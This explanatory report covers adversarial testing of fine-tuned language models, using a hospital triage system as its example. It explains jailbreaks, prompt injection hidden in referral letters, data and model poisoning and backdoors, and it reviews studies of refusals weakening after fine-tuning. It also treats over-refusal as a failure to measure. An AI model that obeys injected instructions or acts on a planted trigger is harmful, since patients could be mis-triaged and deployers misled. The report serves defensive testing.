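# Testing fine-tuned AI models against prompt injection, jailbreaks and data poisoning

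## What is tested, and against which attacks

Adversarial testing of a language model means deliberately attacking it under controlled conditions and counting how often the attacks work. Developers do this because a model that handles ordinary questions well may still misbehave when someone tries to make it. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, on a smaller set of data, to suit it to a task or field. The result is a different model whose resistance to attack can differ from the original's, so it needs its own testing even if the original developer tested carefully.

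Most of the testing concerns jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoned training data. Each reaches the model by a different route, and understanding these routes requires a rough idea of how a model gets its behavior.

### Where abilities and refusals come from

A language model is a neural network with a very large set of numbers, its weights, that determine how strongly the network's units act on one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the first stage of training pre-training. The maker runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns grammar, general knowledge and a good deal that its maker does not want it to pass on.

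Models learn to refuse requests later, in post-training. The maker trains the model on examples of good answers, then rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises those they do not. The learned tendency to refuse sits in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and pharmacology, so a developer who later fine-tunes the model can weaken this tendency without meaning to.

That later developer starts from a base model, which here means the model they received, including any safety training its maker gave it. (The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term only for the product of pre-training.) *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes full-parameter fine-tuning, in which every weight can change, from parameter-efficient fine-tuning, in which the developer trains only a small set of numbers, usually ones added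 to the model.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a widely used fine-tuning method that costs less than retraining all of a model's weights. The developer freezes the original weights and trains an addition to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, with d rows and k columns, the fine-tuned model uses W + BA in its place, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 8, the developer trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The trained addition, called an adapter, is a small file that people can share and download separately from the model. Even a small adapter can have a large effect, because it alters the output of every table it attaches to.

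### A triage system

Suppose a hospital downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on its own records of emergency visits. Each training example pairs a patient's arrival notes with the final urgency level staff assigned. When the system is in use, patients type their complaint into a tablet in the waiting room, and a nurse adds observations. The system fetches earlier records and any referral letter. The model then proposes an urgency level from 1 (see at once) to 5, with a short reason, and the nurse accepts or changes it. Nurses can also ask the model questions in a chat window.

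The EU AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as a high-risk use in point 5(d) of *Annex III*, so the hospital's project falls under the strictest requirements that the Act sets for lawful systems. This makes sense because a wrong 4 looks the same on the screen as a correct one, and a busy nurse may not question it.

### The attacks

Most of the definitions come from two documents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy written for NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Artificial intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), numbered prEN 18282, is a May 2026 draft standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems that the European standards bodies have released for comment.

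A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its maker trained it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues define it as an attack by the system's primary user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". The user might rephrase the request, present it as role-play or lead up to it over several turns.

In a direct prompt injection, an attacker types instructions into a system to make it act against its intended use. Attackers use jailbreaks to get content that the model's maker ruled out for everyone, but they may use injection to get output that is harmless in itself, such as a 1 where the model would have written a 4. Safety training does not teach models to refuse to write the number 1, so a model that resists every jailbreak in a test can still be open to injection.

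In indirect prompt injection, a third-party attacker puts instructions in material that the system reads, such as a web page, an e-mail or a referral letter. The victim is often the person using the system. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to a basic property of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel. They compare it to the decades-old flaw behind SQL injection, where a database runs a visitor's input as a command.

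In data poisoning, which happens earlier, the attacker inserts or alters some of the training data so that the model learns to misbehave. In model poisoning, the attacker publishes a tampered model or adapter, and a developer builds on it. Li and colleagues list model poisoning among their four kinds of attacker access. The attacker only has to post an adapter on a sharing site and wait for downloads.

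Either sort of poisoning can leave a backdoor, misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a single odd word, but Li and colleagues also found published examples that used long text templates, themes or a change of language. They distinguish backdoors from what they call safety alignment drift, a general shift in what a model will refuse that follows further training and needs no trigger. Drift can happen without an attacker, and it can go in either direction. The triage model might become readier to answer dangerous questions, or it might start refusing to discuss a patient who has taken an overdose. A tester with a good list of questions can find drift, but will miss a backdoor unless one of the questions happens to contain the trigger.

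Who attacks, at what stage, and through which channel? The answers separate the attacks more reliably than their names do.

| Attack | Who attacks | Stage | Channel | In the triage system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A user | In use | The user's own input | A staff member uses the chat window to get drug information that the model should refuse |
| Direct prompt injection | A user | In use | The user's own input | A patient types instructions into the tablet to move up the queue |
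| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | In use | Material the system reads | A referral letter carries instructions that the nurse does not see |
| Data poisoning | Anyone who can write to the training data | Before or during fine-tuning | Training examples | Someone alters urgency levels in the archive |
| Model poisoning | A supplier, or someone posing as one | Before fine-tuning | A downloaded model or adapter | The hospital builds on a tampered model |
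| Backdoor | Whoever did the poisoning | Planted in training, set off in use | Poisoned data or component, then a trigger in the input | The model misjudges urgency only for notes that contain the trigger |

Small changes in the hospital's set-up move an attack from one row to another. A patient at the tablet is a user, so any instructions they type there are a direct injection. If the hospital removes the tablet and the nurse copies in the patient's written statement, the same words become an indirect injection, because the nurse is now the user and the patient is a third party. If the archive contains old referral letters and patients' own statements, outsiders have already written part of the training data, so an attacker could poison it without breaking into anything.

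### Where the two sets of definitions part

The American and European texts broadly agree but draw some distinctions differently, which affects how one reads a test report.

Vassilev and colleagues use "direct prompting attack" for any hostile input from the primary user. Jailbreaks are one kind, and direct prompt injection is another, in which the user's instructions are appended to more trusted ones, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions written by the application's designer). CEN-CENELEC defines direct prompt injection more loosely, as crafted input with instructions that an attacker gives a system "in order to influence its behaviour contrary to its intended use". Read literally, that definition includes most jailbreaks. A hospital that reports on "direct prompt injection" in the European sense may therefore have run a jailbreak test, an injection test or both.

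The definitions differ most on data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues limit the term to attacks in which the attacker controls part of the training data. If an attacker plants a document in the collection that a system searches when it answers, they class the attack as indirect prompt injection, because no training takes place and the weights don't change. CEN-CENELEC counts this as data poisoning too, "including poisoning of data used during inference or retrieval processes" (inference is the running of a trained model). So the doctored referral letter could count as an injection in one report and as poisoning in another. Vassilev and colleagues' distinction is more useful to a tester because the two attacks need different remedies. The hospital can delete a bad letter from the collection, but deleting bad training data after training does not undo its effect on the weights.

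The European draft defines model poisoning more narrowly than Vassilev and colleagues do. In the draft's scope, CEN-CENELEC describes it as an attempt to manipulate "pre-trained components used in training", which fits the hospital's case exactly. Vassilev and colleagues include any poisoning that works through control of the model's parameters, such as attacks on federated learning in which one of the many parties training a model together sends corrupt updates. The American glossary also has a separate entry for backdoors, which the European list of terms lacks.

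### The model alone and the system around it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Many systems also have filters that check inputs and outputs for harmful content and block what they detect. A developer who downloads open weights gets the refusals that the maker trained into them, but not any filters the maker runs around its hosted service.

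Testers can therefore attack either the model alone or the whole system. To test the model alone, they send text directly to the fine-tuned model. If they also send the same inputs to the base model under the same settings, any difference beyond chance is due to the fine-tuning. To test the whole system, they attack through the tablet, the letters and the chat window, with the filters and tools switched on, and learn what an actual attacker would achieve.

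Testing only the full system can miss a weak model, because good filters may hide its weaknesses until somebody changes the filters or finds a way past them. Vassilev and colleagues warn that the detection models in such filters can also be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. A test of the bare model cannot show what an attack would do in the full system, because the bare model has no tools. If it follows an instruction hidden in a letter, the tester cannot tell whether the full system would only print a wrong number or also send patient records to an outside address.

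The law applies to the system. The law firm Osborne Clarke wrote in June 2026 that the European Commission's draft guidelines allow several connected AI systems to be classified as one, and that a single module with a listed use then makes the whole system high-risk. Even if only the urgency score does triage, the hospital could not assume that its chat window falls outside the rules.

### Attack success rate

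The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve their stated goal:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Suppose a tester takes 20 requests that the triage model should refuse and tries each in 10 different wordings, for a total of 200 attempts. If the model complies in 30 of them, the attack success rate is 15%. But if those 30 successes fall on 12 of the 20 requests, an attacker willing to try all 10 wordings gets an answer to 60% of the requests. Both figures are correct, so a rate means little until the tester states what counted as one attempt.

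The tester also needs to state the attacker's goal. For a jailbreak, this is usually a useful answer to a forbidden request. For an injection, it is a particular action, such as changing an urgency level. For a backdoor, it is the planted behaviour when the trigger is present, and the tester also needs to know how often that behaviour occurs without the trigger.

### Stripping a model on purpose

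None of these attacks changes the finished weights. The attacker either interferes with the data or components before the hospital has finished training, or talks to the model afterwards. However, someone with a copy of an open model can change its weights by retraining it until it stops refusing. Vassilev and colleagues call this fine-tuning circumvention, and researchers call a model's ability to withstand it tamper resistance.

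*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests how well open-weight models resist tampering by an attacker with full access to their weights and internal representations. The researchers applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 models, running 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack to find the most damaging settings. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied more fully and were more specific and convincing. They kept only the tampered versions that lost no more than a tenth of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

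That is strong evidence that a determined attacker can remove a model's refusals by retraining its published weights. The hospital can learn very little from it about its own patients and staff, who can type into the system but cannot retrain it. A model with poor tamper resistance may still resist jailbreaks well, so the hospital has to measure jailbreak resistance separately, on the version it means to use.

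The two questions overlap in one case, accidental tampering, which Hossain and colleagues also cover. Here a developer fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens its safeguards, which is the hospital's situation. But they report the settings that did the most harm, so their figures describe a worst case rather than an ordinary fine-tuning run. They contrast their work with HarmBench, which tests a model with prompts and leaves its weights unchanged. Prompt-based test suites like this are closer to what the hospital needs, provided it runs them on the fine-tuned model. Hossain and colleagues point out that evaluators often test only the original.

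## How fine-tuning changes a model's resistance to attack

To find out what fine-tuning did to a model, a tester attacks it twice. They run the same attacks on the base model and on the fine-tuned one, have the same judge score both sets of answers, and report the difference:

change = attack success rate of the fine-tuned model − attack success rate of the base model

Suppose the triage model complies in 30 of 200 attempts, as in the earlier example, and its base model complies in 12. The rate has risen by 9 percentage points, from 6% to 15%. Some of that increase may be chance, so it needs a confidence interval. Because both models faced the same 200 attempts, the tester can also check which outcomes changed. The 30 might be the original 12 plus 18 new ones, or 2 of the original 12 plus 28 new ones. In the second case, 10 attempts that worked on the base model now fail and 28 that failed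 now work, so fine-tuning has changed 38 outcomes rather than 18.

Nothing else may differ between the two runs. The system prompt, the maximum length of an answer and the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words) all affect what a model writes. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) that small variations of this kind, such as a different temperature, substantially affected the safety scores of fine-tuned models. Training also involves chance because the software shuffles the examples and starts the adapter from random numbers. Researchers who want to know what a training recipe usually does therefore train several copies. The hospital only needs to test the copy it will install, but it can't assume that a retrained copy would score the same.

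The attack success rate is also easy to misread on its own. A model that refuses every request scores 0%, and so can a model that can no longer write coherent sentences. Testers therefore also ask both models harmless questions that sound dangerous, to measure over-refusal, and check that the fine-tuned model still gives coherent answers.

### Harmless data, fewer refusals

Concern that fine-tuning makes models less safe dates from 2023, when Xiangyu Qi and colleagues published *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Fine-tuning on just 10 harmful examples made ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat answer most harmful prompts. More surprisingly, fine-tuning on several popular datasets with nothing harmful in them also made the models answer significantly more harmful requests. Henderson, Qi and colleagues summarised the results in a 2024 policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing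 Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*.

Later work has mostly confirmed this and shown how much the size of the effect varies. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing the damage. To demonstrate it, they fine-tuned four open models with LoRA on harmless data from up to five fields, with one pass through each dataset. They then averaged each model's refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests. The table gives the rate before fine-tuning and the change afterwards, in percentage points.

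| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less than the models they came from, and the other showed no change. Fine-tuning on the same programming data lowered refusals by 64.5 points in Llama 3.2 3B and by almost nothing in Qwen3 4B. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points between results mean little, but the large falls are hard to attribute to chance.

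These averages hide large differences between benchmarks. After medical fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. If a hospital ran only one of the two, its estimate of how often the model refuses such requests would depend heavily on which one it chose.

Two case studies by Seth and colleagues are closer to the triage system. In one, they trained Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on a medical exam benchmark held steady, but its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. In the other, they trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but on prompts about fair lending, the share of answers that cited protected traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The refusal rate on the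 fair-lending prompts also fell from 8.3% to zero, but this is weak evidence because the percentages are consistent with a set of 24 prompts, in which case the base model had refused only two. A reviewer who checked only general refusals might have missed both the base model's poor results on fair lending and their decline after fine-tuning.

Hospital records contain names, dates and addresses, and there is some evidence that training on such details further weakens a model's refusals. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes an experiment that trained open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that include the weights) on 5,000 real message pairs from a booking-support service. Each model was trained on three versions of the messages, one with personal details removed, one with them left in, and one with them left in and the speakers' roles swapped.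 On SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics, the average share of strong refusals fell from 42.6% in the base models to single digits after fine-tuning, and the damage was worst when the training data contained personal details. Removing these details from its records would therefore be sensible for the hospital on safety grounds as well as privacy grounds. The hospital would still need to retest its model, since the models in the experiment also lost refusals when trained on the cleaned messages.

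### Better on one test, worse on another

In larger comparisons than those above, fine-tuning doesn't always weaken a model, so the direction of the change is uncertain as well as its size. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal fine-tunes, open models adapted under controlled conditions, and their base models, using both general and field-specific safety tests. The changes were large, and models frequently improved on some tests while getting worse on others.

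Medical fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares several families of medical models with the general models they were fine-tuned from. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their bases. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe, and for MedGemma the result depended on the model's size. Overall, medical fine-tuning brought no significant safety benefit. A hospital that chooses a ready-made medical model as its base, assuming its makers considered safety, could therefore get one that is less safe than the general model it came from.

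Some of the disagreement comes from how studies measure safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) object that earlier studies chose their training settings more or less arbitrarily, whereas a real developer picks the settings that work best for the task. They fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets, with four LoRA configurations each, and tested every model on 1,840 harmful questions from four sources after each of five passes through the training data.

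Harmful answers generally became more common after the first one or two passes through the training data, then rarer again. By the end, only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, was more harmful on average than before fine-tuning. Both 8-billion-parameter models were about where they began, and Qwen3 4B had often improved. After training on school maths, the most accurate version of Qwen3 4B gave harmful answers 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0%.

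Seth and colleagues stopped training after one pass, so their table may show models near their worst. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that accuracy on the task was generally highest at the final pass, which is the version a developer would be most likely to use. But longer training doesn't reliably fix the problem, because the results depended on the safety test. In their tests, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same maths problems, ended up safer than its base model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent.

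Some of their models were trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were single letters, and afterwards they often answered harmful questions with a single letter too. Automatic judges are unreliable on such replies, which largely explains why the measured share of harmful answers for Qwen3 4B jumped to 48.7%. The triage model could have the same problem because it learns from examples that end in a number and a short reason, so it might answer a question about poisons with "3". Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest checking whether the answers are coherent before trusting the safety score, and rewriting the test questions in the model's training format.

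### The language of the test

People may write to a fine-tuned model in a different language from its training data. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, ran the largest experiment on this, with 357 models in all. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 1,000 harmless training examples in English and translate them into eight other languages, including Chinese, Hindi, Danish and Irish. They fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families in each language. They then tested the resulting models on SORRY-Bench, both in English and in the language of the training data, using translated prompts that native speakers had checked.

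The training examples had the same content throughout, but fine-tuning raised the compliance rate in some cases and lowered it in others. The base version of Gemma 3 1B complied with 30.2% of the harmful requests in English. That rose to 65.5% after fine-tuning in English and to 76.8% after fine-tuning in Hindi. Qwen3 0.6B started at a very high 83.2% and fell to 69.8% and 36.5% respectively, probably because the model was breaking down, since it also answered fewer harmless requests. Hawkins and colleagues had used an unusually strong training setting. With a gentler one, the two figures for Gemma were 44.1% and 44.8%, still a large rise.

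The results for the larger Gemma 3 4B are more worrying for testers. When the researchers fine-tuned and tested it in English, its compliance with harmful requests barely changed. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the base model did, while fine-tuning in other languages generally lowered its compliance in English. A tester who used only English would have missed that the model had become much easier to misuse in the language its users speak.

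In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) examined how much of the apparent change in resistance after fine-tuning is real. They fine-tuned three copies of Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, from different random starting points on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese. They then gave each copy 291 harmful requests. An automatic classifier flagged 5.2% of the base model's Korean answers and 17.9% of the fine-tuned models', with no detectable change in English. The Korean rate rose just as much when they removed the Korean examples from the training data, so testing only in English, or only in the languages used for training, isn't enough.

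Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read one copy's answers without knowing which model had written them. Each found a rise of between 6.0 and 10.4 points, compared with the classifier's 14.1. One author had done the same earlier and found no clear rise. The rise is therefore probably real but smaller than the classifier's figure, and there is no reason to think the other studies' automatic scores are free of the same problem.

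### Prompt injection

Most of these experiments used the simplest kind of jailbreak, a plain request for harmful content. Resisting prompt injection is a different ability, as the example of the patient who wants a 1 instead of a 4 shows, and there is less evidence on it.

*Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) tested four open models with garak, a free tool from NVIDIA that sends fixed sets of attacks to a model and counts the failures. The models were fine-tuned on *CyberLLMInstruct*, a set of 54,928 instructions and answers built by the same researchers. The table gives the share of prompt-injection tests that each model failed.

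| Model | Base model | Fine-tuned on the original data | Fine-tuned on the reworded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.1% | 68.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.6% | 63.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.8% | 71.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 9.5% | 72.0% | 4.2% |

The first version of the paper led with a different figure, a drop in Llama 3.1 8B's safety score from 0.95 to 0.15. That score came from another tool, DeepEval, where 1 means fully secure. The two figures don't conflict, but they concern different models and use different scales, and readers may see either one cited as the paper's main result.

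The 68.7% is not a fair estimate for an ordinary business or hospital. ElZemity and colleagues trained on what they call "pseudo-malicious" data, which describes step by step how to carry out attacks such as phishing and leaves out only the working code. Training on tens of thousands of compliant answers to such requests directly teaches a model to comply. Garak's injection category also includes well-known jailbreaks, so a model that has simply stopped refusing will fail part of it even if it is no worse at telling instructions from data. The same team used the same data with a new tool, so the study is not a fully independent check on their earlier paper, *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025), which had reported more prompt injection and more disclosure of sensitive information after fine-tuning.

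The last column shows results for models fine-tuned on a rewritten version of the training data. The researchers had another model rewrite every example to keep the technical content but add warnings, legal limits and an explanation of defensive uses. The resulting fine-tuned models failed fewer injection tests than their base models did. So fine-tuning can make a model more resistant, even when the training data covers a dangerous subject, and the wording of the answers in that data can determine whether resistance rises or falls.

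Another way to build resistance is to start from a model that has never learned to follow instructions. A method called JATMO takes a model straight from pre-training and fine-tunes it for a single task, in the hope that it will treat an injected command as just more text to process. Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, trained three such models to summarise product reviews, using 1,500 examples. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which does follow instructions, on the same data. They then attacked all four models with a program that varies and recombines injection attempts. They used one set of 72 attempts to try to make the model add a particular word to its summary, and another 72 to try to make it reveal the date.

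On average, the attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time against a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, 11.1% against Llama 2 7B and 25.0% against a Qwen model with 4 billion. They always succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test compared different models rather than the same model before and after fine-tuning, so it can't separate the effect of single-task training from the other differences between a small Qwen model and GPT-3.5.

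The single-task models also wrote summaries that matched the reference texts much less closely than GPT-3.5's did, with overlap scores of 0.29 to 0.43 against 0.88. GPT-3.5's score is inflated because it wrote the reference texts, but even among the other three models, the best summariser was the easiest to hijack. The single-task models may therefore resist attacks partly because they are less capable. A hospital that wants a chat window for its nurses also can't use this method for the whole system, because the chat window needs a model that does what people ask.

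### Why refusals weaken

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model easier to attack. Each one suggests a quantity that a developer could check instead of running the attacks again.

One explanation is that refusing depends on a small part of the model. Seth and colleagues summarise earlier work finding that safety training is concentrated in a few directions within the weights. On this account, training on a new task changes the weights broadly and overwrites those directions along the way. There is good evidence that something like these directions exists. When Seth and colleagues switched off a single direction in the internal activity of a small Qwen model, the model went from refusing all four of their harmful test prompts to refusing none. Nikkumbh and colleagues added random changes to Tiny Aya, as large as those made by fine-tuning,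 and found no detectable rise in harmful Korean answers, whereas the real fine-tuning had raised them by 14.1 points. The effect of fine-tuning therefore depends on the direction of the weight changes as well as their size.

If overwriting were the whole story, models whose safety-related parts moved furthest should comply most. Hawkins and colleagues checked this. For each model, they took the average internal state on 44 harmful prompts and subtracted the average on 44 harmless ones:

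v = average state on harmful prompts − average state on harmless prompts

Seth and colleagues then measured how far fine-tuning had moved v. In the two Llama models, the smallest movements went with the largest increases in compliance. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, small movements went with more refusals, and larger ones with behaviour closer to the original model's. Fine-tuning in English moved v the most in five of the six models, yet often changed their behaviour the least. The measurement is crude because it uses only 88 prompts and one layer of each network, so it doesn't refute the idea that refusals are concentrated somewhere. It does rule out estimating the risk simply by measuring the internal change. They also cite work that found no clean separation between changes that affect safety and those that affect ability.

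Another possible explanation is that some harmless examples may affect the model in the same way as harmful ones, even though no human reader would see the likeness. Papers by Nikkumbh and colleagues and by Vishnubhotla and colleagues both cite a 2024 study in which Luxi He and colleagues identified the examples in harmless datasets that do the most damage. The results on personal details and on reworded cybersecurity answers also show that the content of the data matters. But the same programming data left Qwen3 4B almost unchanged and removed most of Llama 3.2 3B's refusals, so content can't be the only factor, and any likeness would have to depend on the model as well as the text. Checking the data for harmful material won't reveal the likeness either. Nikkumbh and colleagues screened their training examples with a safety classifier, removed the 26 that it flagged or that contained refusals,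 and still saw the Korean rate rise.

Fine-tuning may weaken a model's resistance simply because most fine-tuning data shows every request being met, which teaches the model to comply. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* gives a similar explanation for medical models, whose training rewards compliance with clinical questions. A result from Nikkumbh and colleagues fits this explanation. They mixed five copies of 47 refusals by the base model into the training data. In the two copies of the model that they compared, the flagged rate in Korean was 6.2%, compared with 15.5% and 18.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, the models also refused about 15% of harmless English questions, up from 9.6% for the base model. The refusals came from the same collection of prompts as the test, so the benefit may be smaller on unfamiliar attacks.

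Finally, fine-tuning might reduce refusals by damaging the model in general. This is partly true. Nikkumbh and colleagues found that Tiny Aya's score on general tasks dropped from 6.32 to 5.89 out of 7. To test whether this damage explained the harmful answers, they fine-tuned the model to summarise news. It became much better at summarising, but the rate of flagged answers in Korean still rose by 4.5 points. The test is not decisive, because the general score fell there too. Stronger evidence against this explanation comes from the clinical assistant, which kept its exam score while its refusal rate fell by almost 30 points, and from Hawkins and colleagues, who found no consistent link between changes in general knowledge and changes in compliance. Severe damage can also make a model comply less, as it did with the smallest Qwen model.

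### What the base model's results are worth

None of these explanations lets the hospital work out its model's resistance from the base model's results. The training data's field, language and apparent harmlessness don't determine it, and neither do the size of the internal change or the model's continued skill at its job. Khan and colleagues point out that this matters for regulators and buyers, who often rely on tests of base models and assume that the safety found in those tests carries over to fine-tuned models.

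Test results from before fine-tuning don't reliably show which model a developer should start from. In tests by Seth and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B refused 78.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and Qwen3 4B refused 65.5%. After both had trained on the same programming data, Llama refused 13.6% and Qwen refused 65.2%.

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, trained with LoRA. Larger models may hold up better, but the base model's report can't show this without tests of the fine-tuned versions. The report is properly used as a baseline for those tests. For the triage system, that means running the attacks again on the version the hospital will install, in each language its patients use, with more than one general set of harmful requests and some written for emergency medicine. If the hospital later retrains the system with another year of records,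 the result is a new model to test, with the earlier results as the baseline.

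## Testing against jailbreaks

Most of the fine-tuning experiments above used plain requests. A fuller jailbreak test also includes the same requests disguised in several ways, and harmless requests to check for over-refusal.

### Choosing the requests

The tester first lists the requests that the model must refuse, because without a list nobody can tell whether a given answer is a failure. A triage nurse, for example, needs to know the dose at which a common painkiller damages the liver, so a model that withholds it from the nurse has failed. Published test sets mostly avoid such cases by covering harms that almost everyone condemns, so the hospital has to write its own rules for the rest.

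The tester then collects requests for each behaviour. Wording matters because a model may refuse a blunt request and answer a vaguer one. AILuminate, a family of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, therefore imitates two types of user, one unsophisticated and the other explicit and technically informed. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes the AILuminate jailbreak test, which starts from 1,200 requests in 12 categories of harm.

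Test requests also become less reliable once they are public, because they can end up in the training data of later models, which may then refuse the familiar wording without being any safer. Gray Swan, which runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, keeps its test items private for this reason, but this means a hospital can't run them on its own model.

### Applying the attacks

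Next, the tester rewrites each request using published kinds of attack. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) compares plain requests with four kinds of attack. The tester can tell the model to act as a character without rules (role-play), present the request as fiction or education (hypothetical framing), claim to cancel the model's restrictions (instruction override), or hide the request in a code, odd spelling or another language (obfuscation). *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) adds long prompts that build up to the harmful request through many steps of reasoning.

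Each kind of jailbreak exploits a different weakness, so a model can resist one and fail against another. Testers should apply every attack to every request, as Goel and colleagues do. A tester who used role-play only on the mildest requests couldn't tell whether the attack or the request had produced the result.

The choice of attacks can change the score a great deal. Suppose a tester uses ten attacks, of which two succeed half the time and eight never succeed. The average success rate is 10%. If the tester drops five of the attacks that never succeed, the average doubles to 20%, although the model hasn't changed. Goel and colleagues found a similar dilution in their results, where the least effective attack had almost no overall effect but counted as much as the strongest. Reporting the success rate for each kind of attack avoids this problem.

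Grouping jailbreaks by kind only helps if testers define each kind the same way, but a single prompt can be both role-play and a hypothetical. MLCommons (2026) published a classification that sorts attacks by how they act on the model and puts each one in exactly one category. It is meant for designing tests and includes no scores.

Disguising a harmful request can also leave the model unable to decode it. The model then gives a harmless answer and appears to have resisted the attack. Goel and colleagues found that all but one of their attacks made at least one system look safer than it had with plain requests. They suggest that some systems had detected the attack and others had failed to understand the request.

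Many tests send a single message, but real users can keep talking. In 2026, Cisco, which sells security products for AI, tested general models with both single messages and longer conversations. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% with single messages to 24.68% in conversations for GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. For some models, the rate was lower in conversations. The hospital's chat window allows long conversations, so a single-message test could greatly overstate or understate its vulnerability to jailbreaks.

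### Collecting and scoring the answers

The tester runs the model with the settings it will have in use and saves every answer in full. Most models generate text partly at random, so one answer per prompt is not enough. If a model complies with a prompt one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of showing a refusal. Repeating each prompt several times gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

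Some attempts produce no answer. Jaiswal and colleagues count these as resistance but record them separately from explicit refusals, which is sensible because a nurse looking at a blank screen doesn't know what went wrong. A filter may also block a request before it reaches the model. Ubicloud, a cloud company that tests models, leaves blocked requests out of its attack success rate and reports them separately. If a filter blocks 100 of 200 attempts and the model complies with 20 of the others, the attack success rate is 10% for the whole system and 20% for the model alone.

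A judge then decides whether each remaining answer is harmful. AILuminate gives the judge the original plain request along with the answer, since an answer to a disguised request can be hard to interpret without it. The tester also needs a rule for answers that are only partly harmful. Jaiswal and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer opens with a refusal and then gives some of the harmful content. Automatic judges make enough mistakes to affect the results, so the tester should check a sample of their decisions by hand.

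### Measuring over-refusal

From the answers to the harmless requests, testers calculate a second rate:

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests

The harmless requests need to resemble harmful ones, because even a very cautious model will answer a question about the weather. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue, the 450 prompts in *XSTest* pair harmless questions that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes. *FORTRESS* (2025), a test of risks to national security and public safety, gives each of its 500 adversarial prompts a harmless counterpart. The pairs show whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones or reacts only to the topic.

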